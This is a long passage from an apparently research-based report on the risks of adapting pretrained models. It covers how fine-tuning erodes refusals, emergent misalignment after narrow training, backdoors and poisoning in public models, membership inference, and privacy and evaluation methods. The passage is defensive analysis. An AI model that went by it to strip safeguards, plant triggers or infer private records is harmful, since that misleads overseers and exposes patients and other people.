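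The drift increased throughout training in all three models tested. In Qwen3, with 8 billion weights, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, rapid drift, then fell below 1 as the drift slowed. This is what one would expect if the weights had crossed the edge of a safe region. But Llama 3.1's safety declined more evenly on one of the two data sets, so the edge may not always be sharp. Training on harmful answers also teaches a model to answer questions in general, so some of the shared drift may have nothing to do with harm.

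A third proposed explanation is overlap between the new data and the safety data. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that this similarity can override safety training. A related idea is gradient conflict, in which training on some harmless examples moves the weights in a direction that undoes refusals.

To test whether avoiding conflict would preserve safety, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. When they measured conflict differently, the figure was 66.7%, and for the most heavily safety-trained version, the low-conflict examples did slightly more damage than random ones. Conflict seems to make the loss of safety worse, but choosing low-conflict examples does not prevent it.

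Wang and colleagues found that the choice of examples matters much more. When they trained Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples they had rated least risky, it gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of harmful requests. The two studies used different ratings and tests, but differences in training intensity probably explain part of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues changed every weight, with a learning rate ten times the one Wang and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. Large enough steps could push a model out of its safe region whichever examples it is trained on.

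Guo and colleagues published the newest explanation, the routing account, in September 2026. They argue that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. When they decoded the model's internal state layer by layer, the signal for refusing still grew towards the last layers, but the signal for complying grew more. The last layer was also about 11 times as sensitive as before to small weight changes for refusals, compared with 1.2 times for science questions.

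They then copied the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing over complying. This is weaker evidence than it looks because a model computes its next word directly from that output, so copying it would restore most of the preference wherever the damage was. The partial recovery after an apology is more convincing, since the apology adds no information about which requests are harmful.

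The first-words, basin and routing accounts are compatible because they describe changes in the text, the weights and the layers, respectively. They differ more in the repairs they imply. If refusals depended on a small, separate set of weights, developers could protect those weights and train the rest. *SafeTune* (2026) cites evidence that safety is concentrated in this way, but also a finding that safety and general ability are not so neatly separated.

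### When narrow training changes everything

Fine-tuning can change more than a model's refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow, flawed task makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Their best-known example used insecure code.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect by fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Testing only whether the model refuses harmful requests could miss much of this, because it may also give bad answers to harmless questions.

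However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect of narrow training on other behaviour varies between questions, and that a model's internal state before that training could help predict which answers would suffer. They also tried several learning schedules, but found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well while behaving better elsewhere. Gentler training seems to help with ordinary data, but it might not help here.

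The data in these experiments differ from ordinary training data for a new field because the answers are bad. A typical set of medical questions teaches correct answers, and there is no obvious reason why training on them would make a model dishonest. The difference is one of degree, though, because real programs often contain security holes and old medical records may follow treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

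Random noise seems less dangerous than consistently bad advice. In some runs, Paramkusham altered about 60% of the training examples, mostly by adding misleading statements. This did not systematically increase unsafe answers or reduce accuracy on the test of misconceptions. But many of the altered examples kept their correct answers, and Paramkusham did not test for the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues described.

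### Protecting safety during training

Alssum and colleagues treated the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting and tried methods that other researchers had developed to prevent it. The best known, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for refusals:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

*L* with the subscript "task" is the usual loss on the new data, *θ* is a weight, and *F* estimates how important that weight is for refusals. Dark experience replay instead keeps a small store of harmful requests, together with the scores *z* that the safe model gave to possible next words. During fine-tuning, it penalises the new model *f* for giving different scores:

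$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2$$

The table gives results for Llama 2 as percentages. "Gradient correction" adjusts any training step that would worsen performance on stored safety examples. "Matching internal states" keeps the model's last internal state on the new data close to the safe model's. "Merging" is done after fine-tuning and combines the weight changes from fine-tuning with those from safety training.

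| Method | Unsafe answers, maths | Maths solved | Unsafe answers, reviews | Reviews correct | Unsafe answers, code | Programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Gradient correction | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Matching internal states | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
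| Merging | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

Replay nearly eliminated unsafe answers and lowered the score on the new task by at most 2.8 points. Protecting individual weights worked badly. It left many unsafe answers after fine-tuning on mathematics and more than halved the score on programming. This fits the finding that safety and general ability share weights.

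Replay also protected against harmful examples hidden in the customer's data. When these made up 10% of the mathematics set, the attack success rate was 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3% with replay. Cutting the number of stored safety examples from 250 to 50 raised the rate only to 3.5%.

Mixing in safety examples can backfire, however. When Paramkusham added general conversations from a public safety data set to the field data, the attack success rate rose by an average of 9.6 points over field data alone, and by up to 45 points in individual cases. Alssum and colleagues had replayed refusals from the model's own safety training, along with the safe model's scores. Paramkusham replayed only text, without scores, from a source unrelated to the models' safety training. That text may have taught the models weaker safety behavior than they already had.

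Developers can also try to repair the model after fine-tuning. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but in one case accuracy on a reading test fell by 10.6 points.

### Choosing examples and adjusting the training

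Wang and colleagues used their drift measurements to score each training example before fine-tuning. For an example *z*, they calculate the change Δ*W* that one training step on it would make to each part *m* of the network. They then compare its direction with the directions that lead to a harmful model and to a safer one:

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert}\cdot\big(\hat V_m^{\text{danger}} - \hat V_m^{\text{safety}}\big)$$

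To check the scores, they used them to rank the examples in Dolly, another set of everyday instructions, and trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 on groups of 1,000. The share of unsafe answers fell steadily from 79.8% for the riskiest group to 4.7% for the least risky. Scores from an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 also worked for the 32-billion-weight version, where the share fell from 28.9% to 2.0%. The Qwen3 scores worked less well for Llama 3.1, which gave unsafe answers 28.0% of the time even after training on the least risky group.

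A developer could use the scores to leave out risky examples, but would lose some of the field data. In medicine, the riskiest examples might well include questions about overdoses or poisons that doctors need the model to answer.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, keep all the examples and change how strongly the model may react to them. Their loss combines learning the task with staying close to the original model's answers:

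$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{drift}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s$$

Here *s* is an estimate of risk between 0 and 1, from either another language model or a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state. If β can range from 0.1 to 0.9, an example with a risk of 0.05 gets a β of 0.14, so the model is fairly free to learn from it. An example with a risk of 0.9 gets a β of 0.82, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

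In their hardest test, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models only on harmful examples. Ordinary training raised the attack success rate to about 97%, while their method, which adjusts a constraint, kept it between 1.7% and 9.1%. A fixed constraint kept it between 4.3% and 14.0%, so most of the protection came from having a constraint rather than from adjusting it. On one model, adjusting it made no difference.

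They report that the method also protects safety on harmless data and keeps task performance competitive. But the design seems better suited to visibly harmful data. Routine medical questions would get low risk scores, so the constraint would be weakest for them, even though fine-tuning on them can also erode refusals.

### Steering the model while it answers

A team that has only a finished specialist model can try to correct it while it runs. In Gan and colleagues' method, the specialist writes the first few words of its answer, and a detector then checks the specialist's internal state for signs that the answer will be unsafe. If the detector finds any, the method adds a correction to that internal state for the next 50 tokens. The correction comes from a general model with better safety training. The specialist then finishes the answer by itself.

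This cut the share of insecure programs from 18% to 14%, a drop of about 14 of the 351 tests. The mathematics model's share of safe answers to sensitive questions rose from 92% to 96%, and the medical model's stayed at 99%. Accuracy in each field hardly changed, but answers took about 1.3 times as long.

Other ways of combining two models can reduce accuracy far more. When Gan and colleagues let a general model directly influence the specialist's choice of words, one pairing's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. The specialist often reached the right answer, but the general model's influence made it continue writing and end on a different number.

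Steering can also reduce emergent misalignment without removing it. In the experiment with risky financial data, steering Llama 3.3 towards honesty cut the share of misaligned responses from 40.7% to 20.8% at best. The model's honesty score rose higher than it had been before the narrow training, so a team that tested only honesty would have thought the problem was solved.

### Do refusal tests measure harm?

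Refusal tests can give wrong results for trivial reasons. Paramkusham's first scoring program looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" with a straight apostrophe. Llama 3.2 often used a curly one, so the program counted many of its refusals as unsafe answers. This made the model's measured attack success rate several times too high, and fine-tuning seemed to have destroyed its safety training.

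Even the corrected program counts every reply without a refusal phrase near the start as a failure. If asked for help with a crime, a model trained on multiple-choice questions might reply with just the letter "B", which the program would count as unsafe even though it provides no help. Using another language model as a judge avoids this mistake, but the judge can make others. *SafeTune* also warns that results differ so much between tests that no single test is a reliable summary of a model's safety.

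A low attack success rate can also hide excessive refusals, because a model that refuses everything would score 0%. Alssum and colleagues tested their models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. After mathematics training with 10% harmful examples, the ordinary model refused 1.3% of these requests and the model with replay refused 14.4%. The model trained by matching internal states refused only 3.0%, but that method failed with 20% harmful examples, when unsafe answers rose to 55.6%.

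Whether replay is worth the extra refusals depends on who uses the model. Suppose a clinic's staff ask 1,000 legitimate but alarming questions a month, for instance about lethal doses, and one request is harmful. If the rates from that test carried over, replay would prevent about 0.74 harmful answers a month and cause about 131 extra refusals. It would reduce total harm only if one harmful answer were worse than about 176 refusals to clinicians. The real refusal rate would probably be lower, since the test requests were chosen to sound dangerous. On a public website with many more harmful requests, replay could easily prevent enough harm to justify the extra refusals.

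## Can adaptation be misused, tampered with or made to leak data?

People can misuse adaptation, tamper with the data or models it starts from, and use an adapted model to infer whose records trained it. Adding more target data does not reliably prevent any of this. Misuse is the best documented of these risks outside the laboratory.

### Who benefits from cheap adaptation?

Ouali and colleagues warned in their impact statement that cheap adaptation could help people with bad intentions. Varshney and colleagues point out that fine-tuning requires neither the large, expensive facilities needed for new uses of nuclear technology nor the special reagents needed for recombinant DNA. The people who make a pretrained model do not control how others adapt it. Within a year of Google's release of BERT, a language model, other people had adapted it for clinical medicine, scientific research and patent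 law. Someone also used an existing image model to build DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic nudes.

Fake images of this kind are now much easier to make. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 public model variants fine-tuned to produce images of identifiable individuals. About 96% targeted women, and many showed signs of being intended for making sexual images without consent. Making a variant with LoRA took as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a consumer-grade computer. Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* puts total downloads at almost 15 million since late 2022, or roughly 430 per variant. These figures don't measure the number of victims. The targets included both celebrities and Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

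Fine-tuning seems to help fraudsters mostly by removing a model's safeguards. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tested language models on romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. The researchers split each crime into a series of harmless-looking questions and compared the answers with what a web search would provide. Current models gave minimal practical help with complex crimes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave substantially more help when fine-tuned to remove their safeguards.

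The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that 88.5% of responses in its fraud tests scored low on practical usefulness. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and almost all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The institute concludes that safety training rather than capability determines the risk of misuse. That is probably too strong, since a model that knew nothing about fraud would be little help even without safeguards. The tests also rated only the models' responses and did not measure actual fraud.

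CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, reports in *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025) that criminal use of AI is at an early stage but accelerating substantially, notably in financial crime, phishing and romance scams. According to Decision Marketing's *Alan Turing Institute calls for new AI Crime Taskforce*, the report also warned that criminals were exploiting open-weight systems with fewer guardrails. But much of this crime may not need fine-tuning, because an ordinary chatbot can write a plausible email.

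None of these cases involves surveillance, the example Ouali and colleagues gave. Unsupervised adaptation would suit surveillance, since a camera operator has plenty of footage and few labels, but organisations that track people have little reason to publish their methods. So the evidence supports the general warning better than it supports that example.

The same saving helps people with good intentions. *Differential Private Deep Learning Models for Analyzing Breast Cancer Omics Data* explains that a single source of genomic data may have few labelled cases, and that transfer learning lets institutions draw on each other's work. The NHS study hinted at the same benefit for the trust with the fewest patients. Small firms are in a similar position, as are speakers of a language with little written text, who could never assemble enough data to train a large model from scratch. Centre for Future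 Generations' *Beyond the binary* says open-weight models broaden access and enable research, but warns that nobody can contain them after release.

Adaptation may save a misuser proportionally more than a hospital, however, because the hospital still has to test the adapted model. Suppose labelling enough images to train a diagnostic model from scratch costs £200,000, testing it costs £50,000, and adaptation cuts the labelling cost to £10,000. The hospital's total falls by 76%. Someone who makes fake photographs can test a model by looking at its output, so the same cut in labelling costs reduces that person's total by 95%.

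Download counts don't show whether the harm exceeds the benefit, because an earlier diagnosis and a humiliating fake image affect different people in different ways. But more target data doesn't reduce misuse. Extra photographs of a person would, if anything, make the fakes more convincing, and since 20 are enough, most people can't protect themselves by posting fewer.

### Altered source data

A hospital that adapts a model may unknowingly use data that someone else has altered. Wu and He (2021), in *Indirect Invisible Poisoning Attacks on Domain Adaptation*, showed that unsupervised domain adaptation is vulnerable to this. Their attack changes only the source data but causes errors in the target domain.

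*Trustworthy Transfer Learning*, a survey by Wu and He (2025), describes three constraints on such attacks: the altered images must still look natural, the attacker must not touch any target data, and the attack must not raise either the error rate on source data or the measured distance between the two domains' inputs. Within those limits, the attack moves the altered source data as far as possible from the original, with distance measured over inputs and answers together.

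An engineer without target labels can check only the source error and the distance between domains, and neither check detects the attack. They also missed the problem in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, where an unlucky choice of representation matched the wrong classes across domains. An attacker can deliberately make such a mismatch more likely, for example one that matches healthy patients at the district hospital with sick patients at the university hospital.

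Altering a small part of the data is usually a weak attack on ordinary training. *On the Effectiveness of Poisoning against Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives an upper bound on the extra test error that added bad examples can cause, which helps explain why earlier attacks barely reduced the accuracy of deep networks. The effect is this limited only when training and test data come from the same distribution. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) tested several kinds of added data, some mislabeled and some correctly labeled, and found ways to cause large errors on the target data in current adaptation methods.

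The difference probably arises because correct labels normally outweigh a few bad ones. If someone alters 50 of 5,000 X-rays, most images similar to those 50 still have the right diagnosis. In unsupervised adaptation, no target image has a diagnosis, so nothing in the target data can outweigh a bad match.

Labelled X-rays would change this, but more unlabelled ones would not. If the hospital expected a 10% error rate, it would expect about 20 errors in 200 of its own labelled cases. An attack that raised the rate to 40% would produce about 80, too many to attribute to chance. An attack confined to one rare disease could still escape notice, since the 200 cases might include no patient with that disease.

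### Altered public models

Many hospitals would start from a public model rather than from another hospital's data. An attacker can put a backdoor in such a model by altering its weights so that it behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, and then gives an answer the attacker chose. A backdoor resembles the yellow square that survived adaptation in Salman and colleagues' experiments, except that the attacker can choose a trigger the next user's data are unlikely to contain.

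Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so later attacks focused on the lower layers of the network, according to Wu and He's survey. They also cite experiments in which larger language models were more susceptible to altered training data than smaller ones, so a more capable base model is not necessarily safer. Researchers ran these attacks on their own models. The results show that a planted fault can survive fine-tuning, but not how often public models contain one.

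An outsider can also exploit a public base model without tampering with anything. If a hospital fine-tunes a model that anyone can download, the outsider can get a near copy of the lower layers of the hospital's model. Researchers have used only a public model to design inputs that fool models fine-tuned from it.

If the developer trained the base model to withstand such inputs, adapted versions also tend to inherit some of that resistance. Theory supports a guarantee when the features are robust and engineers train only a new last layer (linear probing). This method therefore preserves a base model's defences for the same reason that it can preserve its biases.

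Checking a file's origin solves part of the problem. A publisher can release a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file, together with a digital signature. If the hospital's copy gives the same code, nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it. Comparing the codes would reveal a tampered copy on a download site, and the signature would expose an impostor using the publisher's name.

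But a valid signature can't rule out faults introduced before signing. If the publisher trained on altered data, or an employee planted the fault, the hospital receives an authentic copy of a faulty model. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches the adapted model. The next user has to trust the hospital's own signature and its record of which model it started from.

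Varshney and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers had proposed documents listing a model's origin and safety properties, but that these didn't seem to be widely used. The proposals also didn't cover how those properties change after fine-tuning.

A few defences target the fault itself. One hides random words in a language model's input and checks whether the answer changes, because hiding a trigger tends to change the answer more than hiding an ordinary word. This works while the model is in use, so the hospital doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance. Another defence pushes the fine-tuned model away from the pretrained one during training, but this may also remove some of the knowledge that made the pretrained model useful.

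The effect of more target data depends on its source. Clean data from the hospital's own patients may weaken a planted fault, but it cannot be relied on to remove one whose trigger never appears in that data. Data from strangers, such as instructions collected from the internet, can raise the risk because attackers can plant triggers in fine-tuning data too.

### How a model reveals who trained it

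A hospital's target data are often scarce and private. Membership inference is an attack that tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital fine-tuned a model only on X-rays from tuberculosis patients, anyone who learned that a neighbour's X-ray was used would also learn that the neighbour had tuberculosis. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Information Leakage in Deep Transfer Learning* (2020) also describes property inference, which reveals facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share that belongs to a minority group.

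Membership inference works because models usually fit their training examples slightly better than other examples. In a strong version, the attacker already has the neighbour's X-ray and can query the hospital's model. The attacker trains many imitation models on similar data, some with the X-ray and some without. Suppose the models trained with the X-ray give the correct diagnosis a probability of about 97%, and the others about 91%. If the hospital's model gives 96%, the X-ray was probably in its training data.

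Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, measured how this danger changes with the amount of data. They fix the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of people the attack wrongly identifies as members, and ask how far the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of real members it identifies, exceeds it. For *S* training examples per class and some constant *c*, their simplified model gives approximately:

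$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{S}}$$

In the simplified model, the classifier compares each input with the average of the *S* records in its class. Adding one person's record moves that average by an amount proportional to 1/*S*, while random variation in who else is included moves it by an amount proportional to 1/√*S*. One person's effect relative to that noise is therefore proportional to 1/√*S*, so it shrinks as the number of records grows.

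Experiments with fine-tuned image models matched this fairly well. But the number of people exposed can rise even as the rate falls. Suppose the attack's advantage is 4 percentage points with 100 patients per class, so it identifies about 4 more members than false alarms would account for. With 400 patients per class, the advantage falls to 2 points, so each patient is safer on average, but the number exposed doubles to about 8.

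The most exposed patients also gain much less from the extra data. In one medical image dataset, the exponent for the most vulnerable example was about 0.27, compared with 0.5 in the simplified model. Halving that person's exposure would therefore take roughly 13 times as much data, instead of four times. Having more classes also tended to increase exposure, although the pattern was less clear.

Fine-tuning may still leak less data than training from scratch. The formula that Tobaben and colleagues fitted to fine-tuned models underestimated the leakage from models trained from scratch, perhaps because every weight in those models is learned from the private data. The comparison is uncertain because the from-scratch results came from a stronger version of the attack.

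A model can leak the contents of its input as well as membership in its training data. *Is a Win–Win possible?* tested whether an attacker could reconstruct a DNA sequence from the list of numbers a model computes from it. After fine-tuning, the attacker's accuracy fell from 39% to 27% for one model, BERT-Large, but rose from 37% to 46% for another, GPT2-Medium. A laboratory therefore could not assume that adaptation had made its model either more or less private.

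### Privacy through noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person's presence in the data. It requires that the results of training be almost equally likely with or without that person. For a training method *M*, any two datasets *x* and *y* that differ in one record, and any set *R* of possible results:

$$P(M(x) \in R) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(y) \in R) + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, if ε is 1, a person's presence in the data can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7. An attack that wrongly labels 1% of outsiders as members can then correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members. If ε is 5, the factor is about 148, and an attack with the same 1% error rate could identify almost every member without violating the guarantee, though real attacks may identify far fewer.

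Tobaben and colleagues estimated how many examples per class ordinary fine-tuning, without added noise, would need to hold their attack to the same limits. The table gives their estimates for a task with two classes. The percentages are false-positive rates.

| ε | Average person, 10% | Average person, 0.1% | Most exposed person, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 19,000 | 7 million |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 88,000 | 260 million |
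| 0.25 | 5,400 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |

The largest figures are extrapolations far beyond the data, and a stronger attack would raise all of them. But no hospital has seven million labelled cases of one disease, so a hospital can't realistically protect its most unusual patients by collecting more data.

Engineers usually train a network with differential privacy by computing the gradient for each example, shortening any that are longer than a fixed limit, and adding random noise to the sum of all the gradients. The limit caps any one person's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

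Both steps reduce accuracy, but pretraining helps offset the loss, so adaptation can help protect data as well as leak it. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes chest X-ray models that were pretrained on public images and then fine-tuned with differential privacy. Their AUROC closely matched that of models without differential privacy. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (Rehn, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes combining pretraining with differentially private fine-tuning as the current state of the art for training large models under privacy constraints.

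### Private for everyone, less accurate for some

Sousa, Trügler and Kern (2025), in *Assessing the impact of differential privacy in transfer learning*, tested two private training methods on two older types of network, one used mostly for images and one for sequences such as text. Private training widened the accuracy gaps between groups and between domains. It could also undo the accuracy gains from transfer learning. The paper gives the example of a lender that denies credit to people who need it.

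Shortening the gradients helps explain why. Suppose the limit is 1. A typical adult's X-ray produces a gradient of length 0.8, which stays unchanged. A child's X-ray, which is unlike most of the training data, produces a gradient of length 4, and training shortens it to 1, discarding three quarters of the correction. Earlier studies found that underrepresented groups tend to produce larger gradients, and that even a group with plenty of data can suffer if its data are more complex.

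Other researchers had suggested that this unequal effect mostly disappears when engineers choose settings such as the learning rate for private training, instead of reusing those from ordinary training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on small networks and found that it often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the effect. The results varied between datasets and measures. On a dataset for predicting incomes, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUROC.

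Each setting tried on private data also leaks a little more information. Very strong privacy can narrow the gaps between groups, but only because the model's predictions become closer to random for everyone.

Rehn and colleagues report that a higher limit on gradients works better under strong privacy, contrary to earlier theoretical advice. A higher limit would cut less from the child's gradient, so it might also help small groups. But the noise has to grow with the limit, and their finding is about overall performance, not performance on small groups.

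Unusual patients often need the protection most, because their records leave the clearest trace in an ordinary model, but private training also discards the most information from them. More target data improves accuracy, since the same amount of noise has less effect when spread over more patients. For the child in the example, though, another thousand adult X-rays would help much less than another hundred from children.

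## How should an adapted model be checked, and who is responsible for it?

No single test can show that an adapted model is safe, so a hospital needs several checks that can each find problems the others miss. The table lists them in the order a hospital would normally do them.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score the match between source and target | Which source models are poor candidates | Whether a good match gives correct answers |
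| Test on held-out local cases | Errors overall, by disease and by group | Diseases and groups too rare for the sample |
| Retest old cases and other behaviours | Abilities that training has damaged | Faults nobody thought to test |
| Run the model silently | Performance and alarm numbers on current patients | How doctors respond to the alarms |
| Monitor it in use | Later changes in performance | Harm that occurs before the evidence builds up |

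### Can a score predict transfer?

A score that exposed poor source models before training would save a lot of work. Cao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility and Transferability of Transfer Learning*, propose one that they call transfer risk. Despite its name, it measures how badly two tasks match, not harm to people. One part, *E* with the superscript *I*, is the distance between the source inputs and the target inputs. The other, with the superscript *O*, is the distance between the transferred model's outputs and those of the best possible target model. In the simplest version, a weight λ combines them:

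$$C = E^O + \lambda E^I$$

Nobody knows the best target model in advance, so the researchers compared the outputs with the distribution of correct target labels instead. They used the Office-31 images and trained only the last layers on half of the target data.

| Source → target | Transfer risk score | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon → webcam | 0.224 | 80.9% |
| Digital camera → webcam | 0.201 | 87.8% |
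| Amazon → digital camera | 0.214 | 83.1% |
| Webcam → digital camera | 0.052 | 94.5% |
| Webcam → Amazon | 0.330 | 66.9% |
| Digital camera → Amazon | 0.353 | 66.6% |

Lower scores go with higher accuracy throughout the table, but the researchers chose the exact formula to maximise that correlation. Part of the pattern also comes from the Amazon pictures, which were a difficult target for both sources. An engineer usually has a fixed target and wants to choose a source. For all three targets, the better source had the lower score, which would happen one time in eight if the scores were random.

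For linear models with normally distributed data, Cao and colleagues prove that a version of the score is at most the extra squared error from using the source model instead of the best target model. A high score can therefore rule out a source model, but a low score doesn't show that the model is suitable. Suppose the input *x* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the correct prediction is *x*, and the source model predicts −*x*. The two sets of predictions have the same distribution, so the score is 0, but the average squared error is 4, four times the error from always predicting 0.

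Cao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Transfer Learning and its Applications in Finance*, then applied the idea to share portfolios. They adapted a portfolio of ten US stocks to ten stocks in another country, with a penalty for moving far from the original portfolio. They judged the result by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability. The risk score added the inverse of the US portfolio's Sharpe ratio to the distance between the two sets of returns.

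Across 1,000 random selections of US stocks for each country, the correlation between the score and the final Sharpe ratio was about −0.60 in Britain, Brazil, Germany and Singapore, so the score accounts for roughly 36% of the variation in that ratio. For portfolios moved between industries within the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the correlation ranged from −0.88 for health care to 0.04 for energy. Among companies outside the index, it ranged from −0.67 for information technology to 0.17 for utilities. Each industry correlation is based on only ten source industries, so a moderate one could easily be chance.

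A more serious problem is that the researchers used the same target test data to calculate the distance and to judge the portfolios. In the cross-country test, those data ran from February 2020 to September 2021, so an investor choosing a portfolio in February 2020 could not have known the score. The results show that the score can describe a good match afterwards, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that it is a useful estimate before training.

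The paper also tested predictions of a technology company's daily returns. The score's correlation with the squared error was 0.96, but its correlation with how poorly the predictions tracked the actual returns was only 0.17. A hospital could use such a score to narrow a list of source models, but it would still have to test the one it chose.

### How many local cases are enough?

The most direct test compares the adapted model's answers with the correct diagnoses of local patients whose data were not used in training. The main difficulty is finding enough sick patients. If 2% of patients have pneumonia, a random sample of 400 includes about 8 cases. If the model finds 4 of them, its measured recall is 50%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%. With 5,000 patients, if the model finds 50 of about 100 cases, the interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

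If the hospital wants to be 95% confident that recall is at least 90%, it needs a sample of at least 29 cases, and the model would have to find every one. A model with a recall of exactly 90% would do so only 4.7% of the time (0.9 to the power 29), but a model with a true recall of 95% would pass only 23% of the time. With 200 cases, the hospital could allow up to 12 misses, and the model with 95% recall would pass about 80% of the time. At 2% prevalence, finding 200 cases means labelling about 10,000 random patients.

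By contrast, a few hundred labelled X-rays may be enough to fit a new last layer. Showing that the model is safe could therefore take over 30 times as many labels as adapting it. The same imbalance affects language models. Guo and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with 100 examples. To be 95% confident that a model answers fewer than 1% of harmful requests unsafely, a tester would need 299 requests with no unsafe answers.

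Reporting results by group takes still more data. If the hospital wants equally reliable figures for men and women under and over 70, it needs about 200 cases from each of the four groups. The cases must also come from separate patients, unlike the deep cancers at Hirosaki, where many overlapping patches came from a few growths.

Engineers can also spoil a test set by using it repeatedly. Suppose they compare 20 versions of a model on the same 100 cases and every version has a true recall of 90%. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will look about 5 percentage points better than it is. The hospital should choose a version using one set of patients and test it on another, preferably from a later period.

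The hospital could get some of this evidence with much less work by finding 200 confirmed pneumonia cases in its records and measuring the model's recall on those, instead of labelling 10,000 random patients. But this would leave out patients whose pneumonia nobody diagnosed, and those may be the hardest cases for the model too.

If the hospital only wants to know whether adaptation improved a yes-or-no model, doctors need to label only the X-rays on which the old and new versions disagree. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those X-rays don't affect the difference in their number of errors. Suppose the versions disagree on 150 of 5,000 X-rays. Labelling those 150 shows exactly how many more or fewer missed cases and false alarms the new version had in the sample.

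An apparent improvement may be due to chance. If the new version finds 10 cases that the old one missed and misses 4 that the old one found, it has gained 6 cases, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. This comparison also can't reveal cases that both versions missed, so it can't show whether either is good enough to use.

When labels are very scarce, they may be more useful for checking the old model than for retraining it. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes leaving the old model unchanged and training a small audit model to predict when the old model is correct. In one constructed example, the old model becomes steadily less reliable as a single feature increases. The audit model only has to learn that trend, while a flexible model retrained on the same few labels might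 fit random errors and become overconfident. If nothing has changed in the new setting, retraining could damage a model that works. A hospital could use the audit model to send doubtful cases to a doctor, but this would not improve the old model's answers.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Many hospitals will have far more unlabelled cases than labelled ones. A classifier usually gives a probability for each answer, so engineers can estimate its accuracy on the unlabelled cases by averaging the probabilities of the answers it chose. If the average is 90%, they estimate that 90% of the answers are correct.

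Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers first correct the probabilities on labelled source data. A common correction divides the model's raw scores *z* by a number *T*, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

If the scores for "pneumonia" and "healthy" are 2 and 0, the probability of pneumonia is 88% when *T* is 1 and 73% when *T* is 2. Engineers choose the *T* that makes average confidence equal to accuracy on held-out source cases, then use the same *T* on the unlabelled target cases.

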